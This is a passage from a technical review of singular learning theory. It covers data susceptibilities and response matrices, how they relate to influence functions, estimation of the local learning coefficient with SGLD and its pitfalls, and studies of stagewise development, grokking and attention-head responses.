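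Murfet largely conceded the point. He distinguished between how any model with more weights than data can generalise and why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thought SLT was close to answering the first question, apart from the problems of finite data and gradient descent. He thought it was far from answering the second, which it reduces to asking why λ is low for neural networks on natural data. He also agreed that introductory posts about SLT had led some readers to think the whole puzzle was solved. He thought the theory's value lay in explaining sudden changes during training and how internal structure emerges, and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful there.

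## How a change in the data moves the model

SLT researchers use susceptibilities to show which training examples pushed a network towards a particular behaviour, which even a reliable ranking of whole solutions would not reveal. A susceptibility measures how much some property of a model would change if its training distribution shifted slightly. Baker and colleagues borrowed the idea from physics, where a susceptibility describes how strongly a material responds to a weak outside influence, such as a magnetic field.

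### From a shift in the data to a covariance

To shift the data, a researcher picks a second distribution q′, the probe distribution, and mixes a little of it into the training distribution q:

q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′.

If q is general web text and q′ is legal text, setting h to 0.01 replaces 1% of the web text with legal text. Loss is an average over the data, so the loss on the mixture is L(w) + h·ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss at weights w on the probe distribution minus the loss at w on the training distribution.

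Let φ be an observable (from here on, π stands for the prior). Its posterior average under the mixed data is

⟨φ⟩_h = ∫ φ(w)·exp(−nβ[L(w) + hΔL(w)])·π(w) dw ÷ ∫ exp(−nβ[L(w) + hΔL(w)])·π(w) dw.

Only the exponentials depend on h, and differentiating them at h = 0 multiplies each by −nβΔL(w). The quotient rule then gives the derivative of the whole average:

d⟨φ⟩_h/dh = −nβ·( ⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ ) = −nβ·Cov[φ, ΔL].

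Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility χ as this derivative divided by nβ, which leaves

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL].

The covariance uses only the posterior for the original data. A researcher can therefore sample weights from that posterior and calculate how the average would respond to a small change in the data, without training or sampling again.

This works because the shift only rescales the density of existing weight settings, multiplying it by exp(−nβhΔL(w)) before normalisation. Settings that do relatively well on the probe data gain density, and the others lose it. If the settings that gain also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ rises. If φ is unrelated to ΔL, the average doesn't change. The variation among the sampled networks shows which settings would gain density and what they have in common.

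The formula can be checked on a model with a single weight. Suppose the model predicts that the data follow a normal distribution with mean w and variance 1, so that its loss on a data point z is (z − w)²/2 plus a constant. If the data have mean 0 and the prior is flat, the posterior for w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/(nβ). Mixing in a fraction h of data from a probe distribution with mean m moves the data mean to hm, so the posterior average of φ = w also moves to hm. The derivative of that average with respect to h is m, and dividing by nβ gives χ = m/(nβ). The covariance side of the formula gives the same result, because ΔL(w) is −mw plus a constant, so −Cov[w, −mw] is m times the variance of w, or m/(nβ).

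With sampled networks, the calculation is simple arithmetic. Here are four draws, each with a quarter of the posterior at the start:

| Draw | φ | ΔL | φ × ΔL | Share of the posterior at h = 0.01, nβ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 24.50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 24.75% |
| 3 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 25.25% |
| 4 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 25.50% |

The average of φ is 1.5, the average of ΔL is 0 and the average product is −0.7/4 = −0.175, so the covariance is −0.175 and χ is 0.175. The formula predicts that the average of φ will rise by nβ·h·χ = 10 × 0.01 × 0.175 = 0.0175. Recalculating the average with the new shares gives 1.5175, as predicted.

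However, the prediction is a straight line and fails for large shifts. At h = 1, when the probe data have completely replaced the training data, it gives an average of 3.25, which is higher than φ in any of the four draws. The actual reweighted average is 2.64.

### The response matrix

Instead of a whole probe distribution, a researcher can use a single example z, which for a language model means one token together with the text before it. The susceptibility is then

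χ_z(φ) = −Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L],

where ℓ_z is the loss on that example. In the one-weight model above, this equals z/(nβ), so a data point above zero pulls the average of w up and a point below zero pulls it down. Averaging z/(nβ) over a probe distribution with mean m gives m/(nβ) again. The same holds in general, as *Towards Spectroscopy* showed for language models: the susceptibility to any probe distribution is the average of the per-example susceptibilities over that distribution. Over the training distribution itself they average to zero, because adding more of the same mixture changes nothing.

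Researchers usually track several observables at once and arrange the results in a response matrix, with a row for each observable and a column for each example. The entry in row i and column j is the response of observable i to extra weight on example j.

*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) uses a standard model of a magnet to explain how such a matrix can reveal hidden structure. The model is a 20 × 20 grid of "spins", each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. A wall across the right half separates an upper region from a lower one, and both are open to the left half. For two spins in each of the three regions, Elliott and Murfet measured how the spin covaried with the total spin of every region. The covariances were about 25 to 41 within a spin's own region, 11 to 16 from either right-hand region to the left half, and at most about 1 across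 the wall. Someone who saw only these numbers could infer that two of the regions are separated and that the third connects them.

The result depends on temperature, though. In a second grid, a wall with a single gap separated the left half from the right. At a moderate temperature, a spin on the left covaried more than 25 times as strongly with its own half as with the other. Near the critical temperature, where correlations extend across the whole grid, the ratio fell towards 1, although the wall had not changed. In a neural network, the sampling parameter β acts as an inverse temperature, so the choice of β can affect how much structure appears in the matrix.

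To find patterns in a large response matrix, researchers apply a singular value decomposition. A small made-up matrix shows what it does:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable A | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Observable B | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |

The decomposition splits this matrix into two modes. In the stronger one, adding weight to examples 1 and 2 and removing it from 3 and 4 raises A and B together. In the weaker one, which has half the strength, adding weight to examples 1 and 3 and removing it from 2 and 4 raises A and lowers B. In general,

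χ = Σ σ_k·u_k·v_kᵀ,

where v_k is a pattern across examples, u_k is a combination of observables and σ_k is the strength of the link between them. Shifting the data along v_k moves the observables only along u_k. Wang and Murfet call the v_k principal data patterns and the u_k principal structures. If the observables are attention heads, u_k shows which heads respond together to the examples in v_k.

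There is some theoretical reason to expect the modes to be meaningful. *Towards Spectroscopy* shows that a token's susceptibility is a sum over modes of the data distribution, which formalize the patterns in text. Baker and colleagues use a similar result to write the response matrix as a product of two matrices, one linking the probe data to these patterns and the other linking the patterns to the observables. If a few patterns dominate, a few modes of the response matrix will too. But the decomposition into modes makes every v_k orthogonal to the others, and likewise every u_k, while real patterns in text may overlap. A single mode can therefore combine several patterns, so a researcher needs other evidence before treating it as a mechanism.

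### Plain losses and component observables

The simplest observables are losses on chosen sets of inputs, such as the benchmark sections that Wang and colleagues track. A negative entry in their matrix means extra weight on a training pair lowers the expected loss on that section. If the observable is the loss on a single example, the entry is minus the covariance between the losses on two examples, which is the Bayesian influence function from earlier work. These matrices can show which data affect which behaviour, but not where in the network the effect arises.

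To locate the effect, Baker and colleagues use component observables, which record the extra loss from changing one component's weights alone. If the changes to a head's weights that make a certain token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, the head probably helps to predict that token. The susceptibility, after subtracting the head's average across examples, is then negative, and they say that the head "expresses" the token. If the changes that make the token more likely tend to raise the overall loss, the susceptibility is positive and the head "suppresses" the token. Both labels describe correlations across small changes to the weights. Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between these labels and the prediction and suppression neurons that interpretability researchers identify from direct effects on the output.

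Component observables are also harder to estimate. Elliott and Murfet's formula needs two sets of draws, one that varies only the component C and another that varies all the weights. Writing K for the extra loss, the estimated quantity is

−( ⟨K·ΔL⟩_C − ⟨K⟩_C·⟨ΔL⟩_all ).

The true susceptibility equals this quantity multiplied by a factor that depends on the component but not on the example. In practice, nobody calculates that factor, and dividing each component's values by their standard deviation cancels it. The resulting matrix still shows which examples a head responds to most, but not which head responds most strongly overall.

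In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Plummer (2026) considers only observables that take the same value whenever two weight settings give the same predictions. Plain losses meet this condition, but component observables do not, because they depend on which weights changed as well as on the resulting predictions. Their values therefore depend partly on how the researcher divides the network into components.

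### How susceptibilities relate to influence functions

Statisticians have an older method for estimating how a change in the data affects a fitted model, the influence function, which Frank Hampel described in 1974. It follows the single best weight setting w* instead of a posterior average. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*. When the data shift by a small h, the best setting moves by −h·H⁻¹∇ΔL, so an observable φ changes at the rate

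IF = −∇φᵀ·H⁻¹·∇ΔL.

In the one-weight model, H is 1, the gradient of φ is 1 and the gradient of ΔL is −m, so the influence function is m. This matches the derivative of the posterior average. Elliott and Murfet show that for any regular model

χ = IF/(nβ) + terms of order 1/(nβ)²,

so the two methods agree when nβ is large.

In a singular model, the Hessian has no inverse because the loss has zero curvature in some directions. Suppose the one-weight model predicts a mean of w² instead of w, while the data still have mean 0. The loss is now w⁴/2, whose second derivative at w = 0 is zero. The difference ΔL is −mw² plus a constant, so its gradient there is also zero, and the classical formula gives zero divided by zero. The covariance is still well defined. The posterior variance of w² is about 0.27/(nβ), so the average prediction rises at a rate of 0.27m as the data shift.

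People who apply influence functions to neural networks usually make H invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal. In sampling near a trained network, the term that keeps the samples close to w* has a similar effect, because it adds γ/(nβ) to each diagonal entry. Wherever the loss is close to quadratic and both φ and ΔL are close to linear, the local susceptibility is therefore an influence function computed with this constant and divided by nβ. The covariance offers more than an influence function when the loss is far from quadratic over the sampled region, as w⁴ is. It also doesn't require inverting, even approximately, a matrix with as many rows as the network has weights.

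How much the covariance can add to the influence function depends on the observable. A benchmark loss usually has a non-zero gradient at w*, so in a regular model its susceptibility depends mainly on gradients and curvature, as the influence function does. The extra loss K has its minimum at w*, so its gradient there is zero and the leading term of its susceptibility vanishes. The next term depends on the third derivatives of the loss, which describe how the curvature changes from point to point.

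The original one-weight model, with loss w²/2, has constant curvature, so a small shift in the data has no first-order effect on the average of w². Adding αw³/6 to the loss, along with a fourth-order term that keeps the minimum unique, gives w² a susceptibility of about −2αm/(nβ)². Baker and colleagues measured structured component susceptibilities in a small transformer, which Elliott and Murfet take as direct evidence of non-zero third derivatives there. Signals of this kind are harder to measure. In the one-weight example, the number of independent draws needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to nβ, while for φ = w it does not grow.

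### Limits of the linear response

Since the susceptibility is a first derivative, it is accurate only for small shifts in the data, and in a singular model that range can be very narrow. For the model that predicts a mean of w², with nβ = 10,000, the formula gives a rise of 0.027 in the average prediction when the mean of the data rises from 0 to 0.1, but the actual rise is about 0.095. When the mean falls from 0 to −0.1, the formula gives a fall of 0.027, but the actual fall is only about 0.004, because w² cannot go below zero. The range in which the formula is accurate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nβ). In the original model, which predicts a mean of w, the formula is exact for shifts of any size.

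A researcher can also measure the slope further along the path. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* does this with a covariance formula for non-zero h, using weights sampled from the posterior for the mixed data. Each mixture needs its own sampling run, so the method loses its main convenience. Wang and colleagues calculate that their reweighting of the training data went far beyond the range where a linear approximation is guaranteed to hold. They use the formula to choose a direction for the change, and say that their experiments are the only evidence that this direction is useful at that strength.

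The samples also come from the neighbourhood of one trained network. If new data would lead training to a distant solution, local samples may not show this, so susceptibilities cannot predict the abrupt switches between such solutions described earlier. Even within the neighbourhood, the term that keeps the samples near w* reduces the response. In the one-weight model, the average of w moves at a rate of m·nβ/(nβ + γ) instead of m, which is a quarter less if nβ is 300 and γ is 100.

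A posterior average also differs from the result of more training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) contrasts susceptibilities with its own approach of continuing training and observing what the network does. Repeated training runs show how much the response varies by chance. A susceptibility is estimated without such runs, so its standard error reflects only the variation between sampling chains. A precise estimate could therefore still predict the result of any one training run poorly.

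#### From a finite dataset to the true distribution

The derivation used the average loss over the whole training distribution, but researchers have only a finite dataset. One justification for using the dataset needs no further theory. If ρᵢ is the weight on example i, with every weight starting at 1, then the finite-data posterior satisfies

d⟨φ⟩/dρᵢ = −β·Cov[φ, ℓᵢ].

This identity is exact for both regular and singular models at any sample size. However, it only describes how the posterior responds to reweighting this particular dataset, while the susceptibility describes the response to a change in the underlying distribution.

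A companion paper, *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026), connects the two by proving that the estimate is consistent, meaning that its difference from the true value tends to zero in probability, as nβ grows without limit and β tends to zero. The estimate is also asymptotically unbiased under slightly stronger conditions on the data. Both limits hold if, for example, β = 1/log n, the value Watanabe used in his computable criterion for free energy. With a million examples, β is then about 0.07 and nβ about 72,000.

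The one-weight model shows why β has to shrink. The mean of n data points differs from the true mean by a random error of about 1/√n, while the posterior has a width of 1/√(nβ), so the error is √β times the width. At β = 1 the two are equal, but at β = 0.01 the error is only a tenth of the width and barely affects the sampled weights.

The proof assumes that the loss is analytic in the weights, the weights stay within a bounded region and the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. It also requires the losses to have finite fourth moments and limits how much an observable can vary between examples relative to its average. Skalse's objection about analyticity also applies here.

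The theorem also gives no error bound for a dataset of a given size. It shows that the absolute error tends to zero, but in the one-weight model the susceptibility m/(nβ) also tends to zero, so the same would be true of an estimator that always returned zero. The proof gives more reason to trust the estimator, because it matches the leading terms of the averages that make up the covariance. But it assumes exact draws from the posterior and leaves out the error that SGLD introduces.

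### How much of this depends on singular learning theory?

The covariance identity is much older than its use in this programme. Elliott and Murfet trace it to linear response theory in physics and to work on Bayesian sensitivity by Paul Gustafson in the 1990s. Ryan Giordano, Tamara Broderick and Michael Jordan later used it to correct the uncertainty estimates of approximate Bayesian methods. Plummer derives the same kind of identity for changes in temperature,

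d⟨φ⟩/dβ = Cov[φ, log-likelihood],

and notes that it holds whether or not the model is singular. The derivation requires only that the averages exist and that the order of differentiation and integration can be swapped. This supports Vaintrob's view that susceptibilities don't depend on the singular limit.

The consistency proof requires SLT because the usual normal approximation to the posterior fails in singular models. SLT also gives a reason to choose the extra loss as an observable. Watanabe proved that nβ⟨K⟩ approaches the learning coefficient λ as nβ grows. The same average for a single component gives a component-level version of the coefficient, so Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility of a component observable as a kind of rate of change of the local learning coefficient.

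That description holds only loosely. In the model that predicts a mean of w², as in the earlier example of w²x, λ jumps from 1/4 to 1/2 as soon as the mean of the data rises above 0, so λ has no derivative there. The average extra loss at a fixed nβ changes smoothly across the jump, and the susceptibility measures the slope of this loss.

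## Measuring the landscape of real networks during training

Watanabe's result that nβ⟨K⟩ approaches λ also lets researchers estimate the learning coefficient of networks far too large for exact calculation. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) turned this result into a procedure for ordinary trained networks. Other researchers have since applied the procedure to checkpoints, copies of a network's weights saved at intervals during training, to see how the landscape around those weights changes as the network learns.

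### From samples to an estimate

The procedure samples from the local posterior. The distance term in its formula, with strength γ, is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w*, and it replaces a hard boundary around the network. Starting at w*, SGLD repeatedly changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2)·[ −nβ·∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + noise,

where L_m is the average loss on a small random batch of examples, ε is the step size and the noise has variance ε in every weight. The first term in the brackets pulls the weights towards lower loss, and the second pulls them back towards w*. The researcher discards the samples from a warm-up period and uses the rest, w₁ to w_T, to calculate

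λ̂ = nβ·[ average of Lₙ(w_t) − Lₙ(w*) ].

Lau and colleagues reuse the batch losses that SGLD already computes, so each sample takes roughly as much compute as one training step.

For a single weight with extra loss w² and no γ term, the posterior is normal with variance 1/(2nβ). The average extra loss equals this variance, and multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average extra loss is 1/(4nβ), so the same multiplication gives 1/4. Both results match the exact coefficients.

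Watanabe's proof covers a bounded region in which no equally good setting has a lower coefficient than w*. A Gaussian has no boundary, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian version converges to the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof to future work.

### Temperature, localisation and step size

The inverse temperature β sets how close the samples stay to the valley floor, since their average loss above the floor is about λ/(nβ). Lau and colleagues use Watanabe's value, β = 1/log n. With a million examples, this gives a network with λ = 100 an average extra loss of about 0.0014. At nβ = 300, the average would be 0.33, and the estimate would describe the landscape much more coarsely.

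The strength of localisation, γ, controls how far the samples can spread. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the usual aim, which is to cover the minimum around the trained network without reaching neighbouring minima. The effect of γ is easy to calculate for one weight with extra loss hw²/2, where h is the curvature. The true coefficient is 1/2 for any positive h, but the estimate is

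λ̂ = ½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

With nβ = 1,000, this gives:

| Curvature h | Estimate with γ = 1 | Estimate with γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.045 |
| 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.005 |

A direction therefore counts fully towards the estimate only if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ). If a network has many directions with very small curvature, changing γ or β can change the estimate greatly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the localising term ad hoc and proposes a measure of local volume that doesn't use it. That measure needs only a few samples, whereas SGLD may need many passes through the data to converge.

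According to Lau and colleagues, the step size ε matters most in practice. If it is too small, the samples don't spread out fully in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the weights diverge. The team recommends running the sampler until the loss stops rising, and warns that even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. They also check how often a stricter sampler would have accepted each step, and aim for an average acceptance rate of 90–95%.

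Step size and running time can also limit how far the samples spread more tightly than γ does. For their largest test networks, with about 100 million weights, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, γ = 1 and 50,000 steps. In a flat direction, the noise moves a weight by about 0.03 over the whole run, while γ = 1 would eventually let it spread to about 1. How far the samples spread in flat directions therefore depended mainly on when the run ended.

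### Why an estimate can be negative

If w* is a minimum, every nearby setting has at least as high a loss, so the estimate cannot be negative. But a checkpoint from the middle of training usually lies on a slope. The samples then drift toward lower loss, and their average loss can fall below the loss at w*, which makes the estimate negative.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works this out for a linear loss with slope g. The estimate is −(nβ)²g²/γ. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a slope of 0.001 gives −1, enough to cancel the contributions of two well-determined weights. Even if w* is a minimum, the chain can move to a lower one nearby. A smaller step size, a shorter run or a larger γ makes this less likely, but each also makes the sampler explore less of the landscape.

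A slope can also lower an estimate without making it negative. If early checkpoints lie on steeper slopes than later ones, the estimate can rise during training even if the landscape has not become more complex. Barajas-Solano (2026) warns in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that this may explain the low early estimates for small networks trained to solve a heat equation. The estimate later settled at about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random seed tried, although the networks had thousands of weights.

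That agreement is impressive, but the coefficient was estimated at a coarse scale. Barajas-Solano used 256 data points, so nβ was about 46, and with γ = 1 a direction with curvature below about 0.02 contributed less than half its full value to the estimate. Estimates were often negative when the assumed error size was 0.01 instead of 1, which makes the loss term 10,000 times stronger. The experiment doesn't rule out a higher coefficient at a finer scale.

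Cai's June 2026 paper develops an estimate that doesn't use the loss at w*. It builds on Imai's earlier proof that, under suitable conditions, (nβ)² times the variance of the loss across the samples also approaches λ. On the slope described above, this estimate gives +1 instead of −1, so it avoids negative values but is still wrong.

Evaluating the loss on small batches also adds noise, which tends to cancel out in an average but always increases the variance. Cai therefore evaluates each sampled network on several fresh batches, measures how much the loss varies with the weights fixed, and subtracts that part from the variance. Cai proves that the corrected variance is unbiased for the weights the sampler visited, even if the sampler has not settled.

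In five small networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, batch noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the uncorrected variance after 40 passes through the data. Between passes 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in every run, while the corrected variance reached a low point in mid-training and then rose. Cai repeated the measurement with four widths of the Gaussian and found an early fall and a late rise in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width. The correction cannot help if the sampler visited the wrong weights.

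### Checks against known coefficients

Deep linear networks provide the best test at realistic sizes. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, so it can compute no more than a single matrix could. But its landscape is still highly singular, and Miki Aoyagi has derived an exact formula for its learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues generated random networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights, including 54 networks at the largest size. Their estimates closely matched Aoyagi's values, both at the weights that generated the data and at weights found by SGD.

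Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out a weakness in the comparison in *From Global to Local*. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best weight settings, and a randomly chosen setting may have a higher one. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore constructed settings whose own coefficients they could calculate. Some had the lowest possible coefficient, in networks of up to about 100 million weights. Others were less singular, but calculating their coefficients was practical only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

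They tested five samplers. Plain SGLD could give accurate estimates on average at some step sizes, but many runs at those step sizes diverged. Two adaptive versions, which adjust the size of each weight's steps to its recent gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked networks by their coefficients more accurately, which matters more than exact values in many applications.

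Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the coefficient in the most singular settings but was accurate in the others, while the adaptive samplers overestimated it in the less singular ones. This complicates studies of training, because the sampler's bias could change along with the true coefficient as a network moves between more and less singular regions.

No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge when applied to neural networks. Existing proofs generally assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly away from the minimum. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows too fast for the proofs to apply.

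The loss w⁴ shows how SGLD can diverge. Without noise, one step takes w to w(1 − 2nβε·w²). If w² is greater than 1/(nβε), the step overshoots zero and lands further away than it started, and the next step is worse. Because the noise is unbounded, the chain will eventually cross this threshold. With nβ = 10,000 and ε = 10⁻⁵, however, the threshold is more than 50 posterior standard deviations from zero, so a run of practical length would almost never reach it. Something similar may explain why the samplers work in larger networks, but Hitchcock and Hoogland consider their success an open theoretical problem. They think solving it depends on understanding what region a chain effectively explores.

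For networks with nonlinear units, exact values are mostly unavailable. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues offer their algorithm as a way to get reference values for samplers, but it handles only two weights. For real networks, researchers can instead check whether estimates are stable and fit other evidence. When Hitchcock and Hoogland measured individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer, one of the adaptive samplers gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD didn't. When the step size was too large, the adaptive sampler failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. A more basic worry is that sampled weights can leave the region where a network's predictions are preserved, as Ji and colleagues found.

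Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calibrate their estimates for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they compare them only with one another. They trained the network with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, five times for each setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum produced lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Most networks reached almost zero training loss, so the training loss could not have shown these differences. The team removed negative estimates and failed runs by hand, but reports that these were rare.

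### Compression as an independent check

A low learning coefficient means that many nearby settings of the weights work about as well, so storing the weights less precisely should do little harm. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* to check LLC estimates for the Pythia language models, whose true coefficients are unknown.

The argument starts by dividing weight space into a grid of cells with side s. With d weights, each cell has volume s^d. Near the trained network, the settings with extra loss below ε fill a volume of roughly ε^λ, leaving out constants and logarithms. If a cell may be no larger than this region, the coarsest acceptable grid has s = ε^(λ/d). The number of allowed values per weight is proportional to 1/s, so each weight needs about

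b = (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits. At a fixed tolerance ε, the number of bits should therefore rise in proportion to λ. The argument is informal, because a cell with the right volume can still have the wrong shape to fit inside the region.

Urdshals and colleagues also prove a more precise theorem about sending data as a message. The sender first describes a model from an agreed family and then uses it to encode the data. If the family contains the true distribution and the n examples are independent, some scheme of this kind produces a message that is longer than a code based on the true distribution by λ log n, to leading order. For a million examples, the extra length is about 400 bits if λ is 20 and about 1,000 bits if λ is 50. The theorem doesn't cover the practical compression methods in the experiments.

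In the main experiment, the team rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. They did this for checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more values, and the relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98). Models with higher estimates were also harder to compress by other methods, such as replacing a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, but the relationship was closest for rounding.

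Despite the 0.98, the experiment supports the trend but not the formula itself. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and the additional models in the appendix follow a straight line only over certain ranges of training. Urdshals and colleagues describe the line in terms of bits in one place and the number of values in another, but the formula predicts a straight line only for bits. The tolerance is also large for a formula meant for small losses. An extra loss of 0.5 divides the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 1.65 on average. Because λ cannot exceed d/2, the formula allows at most half a bit per weight at ε = 0.5, but even a choice between two values takes a whole bit.

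Training time is another complication. The LLC estimate and the number of values needed both rose during training, and two quantities that rise steadily will correlate even if they are barely related. A closer test would compare networks with different coefficients at the same stage of training. Still, rounding the weights does not use SGLD, so the result makes it less likely that the estimates for large language models are only artefacts of the sampler.

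### Stages in an agent's training

The clearest account of how the LLC changes alongside behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's average reward and the best achievable. It proves a version of the free energy formula for regret and uses it to predict that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. The LLC should therefore rise whenever regret suddenly falls.

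They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In 40% of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent was a network with 15 convolutional layers, which they trained 25 times from different random seeds. The grid is small enough that they could calculate the regret exactly and inspect the agent's choice of move in all 14,520 possible states. They used these choices, not the LLC, to assign each checkpoint to a stage.

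| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose sharply, as predicted. The slope effect could have lowered some of the early estimates, but it would not easily explain why the stage 1 values were so similar across seeds or why the jumps coincided with the changes in policy. The researchers chose these training conditions because two transitions were most common under them. When rewards lost less of their value over time, the agents went straight from stage 1 to stage 3.

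The LLC also changed when behaviour did not. In the second half of stage 3, the estimate gradually declined while the mouse kept taking shortest routes. The researchers interpret this as SGD finding a simpler way to represent the same policy. If they are right, the LLC reflects changes inside the network that behavioural tests would not reveal.

However, the researchers could not have learned from an LLC of 126 that the agent was heading for a corner. They knew this because they had looked at its moves in every state, which would be impossible for a language model. Knowing the agent's goal matters for safety, because an agent whose training had stopped in stage 2 would have pursued the corner rather than the cheese. A developer could use an LLC curve to detect that the policy had changed between two checkpoints, but would still have to find out what the new policy was.

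### Stages in transformers

Hoogland and colleagues had earlier used LLC curves to study language models. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), they tracked a transformer with three million weights and found that its training divided into stages that matched changes in its behaviour. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, changes in the curves corresponded to new linguistic capabilities, and Hoogland's team used the curves to see when certain circuits began to form.

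The word "drives" in their title is stronger than a match in timing can support. The model's behaviour and the LLC both depend on the weights, so both will usually change when training moves a network from one solution to another, whether the geometry caused the move or merely accompanied it. To show that the geometry had a causal role, an experimenter would have to alter it while keeping the loss the same and see whether training then proceeded differently.

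A curve for the whole network also doesn't show where a change took place. In 2025 George Wang and colleagues addressed this by estimating a "refined" LLC for one component at a time, with the other weights frozen. They used these separate curves to detect attention heads taking on different roles during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* suggests using the same method on the layers of an agent, where it might reveal internal changes that don't show in the policy. A refined curve narrows the search to one component, but a researcher still needs to examine that component's activations or test how it responds to particular data to learn what it has started to compute.

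### Memorising and generalising

In the regression experiment by Carroll and colleagues, transformers moved from a general solution to a more complex one that memorised their training tasks. In grokking, the order is reversed, and a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then much later, with no new data, suddenly begins to generalise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective*, a March 2026 paper, studies grokking in networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face. The memorising and generalising solutions both have almost zero training loss, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower coefficient.

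Its researchers used a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input, because they could derive exact coefficients for it. For K hidden units and a clock with p hours, where p is prime, a typical solution has

λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

as long as the network is not too wide. Each hidden unit has 3p weights, 2p leading in and p leading out. One direction is always free, because of the scaling symmetry between incoming and outgoing weights. With p = 7 and K = 10, the network has 210 weights and λ is 100, only slightly below the regular value of 105. Under further conditions, a solution that amounts to only four distinct units has a coefficient of 40. Most of the simplification therefore comes from using fewer distinct units, not from the symmetry that every solution shares.

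The researchers used related formulas for different phases of training and concluded that the memorising solution has a higher coefficient than the generalising one. In their experiments, LLC curves estimated from the training data tracked when the networks began to generalise. The curves are useful because the training loss is already close to zero by then and gives little sign of the change.

The coefficient ranks the two solutions, but the formulas can't predict how long a network will memorise before it switches to the solution that generalises. Watanabe's theory describes what happens as the number of examples grows, while grokking happens on a fixed dataset, so the researchers treat the timing as a separate question about how the optimiser moves through the landscape. Their LLC curves show the transition as it happens.

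## Probing finished models with data

The local learning coefficient gives one number for a network or a component, whereas susceptibilities give a separate number for every example a researcher tries. A few hundred sampled versions of one trained network can therefore produce millions of measurements. It is hard to work out whether these measurements contain a pattern, and whether that pattern comes from the network or only from the text used to probe it.

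### Sixteen heads, one token at a time

Baker and colleagues took the small two-layer transformer introduced earlier and measured the susceptibility of each of its 16 attention heads to individual tokens. They drew 20,000 tokens, along with the text before them, from each of more than a dozen sources, including computer code, patents, court opinions and company emails. As before, a susceptibility below the head's average suggests that the head supports the token that came next, and one above the average suggests that the head opposes it.

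The same token can have either sign, depending on its context. In scientific papers, one head in the first layer tends to oppose "to" as an ordinary English word but support it inside typesetting commands, such as the one that prints an arrow. A head in the second layer opposes the slash in web addresses but supports it in pairs of alternatives like "saving/committing".

A single token can also help explain why a head responds unusually to a whole dataset. One first-layer head had a much more negative total response to code than its neighbour did. Baker and colleagues traced more than a quarter of the gap to the space character, which programmers use heavily for layout and which this head supports more strongly.

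Baker and colleagues then looked for patterns across all the tokens by applying a singular value decomposition to each layer separately. One mode accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second, and all the heads contributed to it about equally. For eight heads on a common scale, these percentages imply an average correlation between heads of about 0.95 and 0.99, so the heads responded almost identically. The mode had word endings, repeated pairs of tokens and closing brackets at one end, and spaces and the beginnings of words at the other. They interpret it as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

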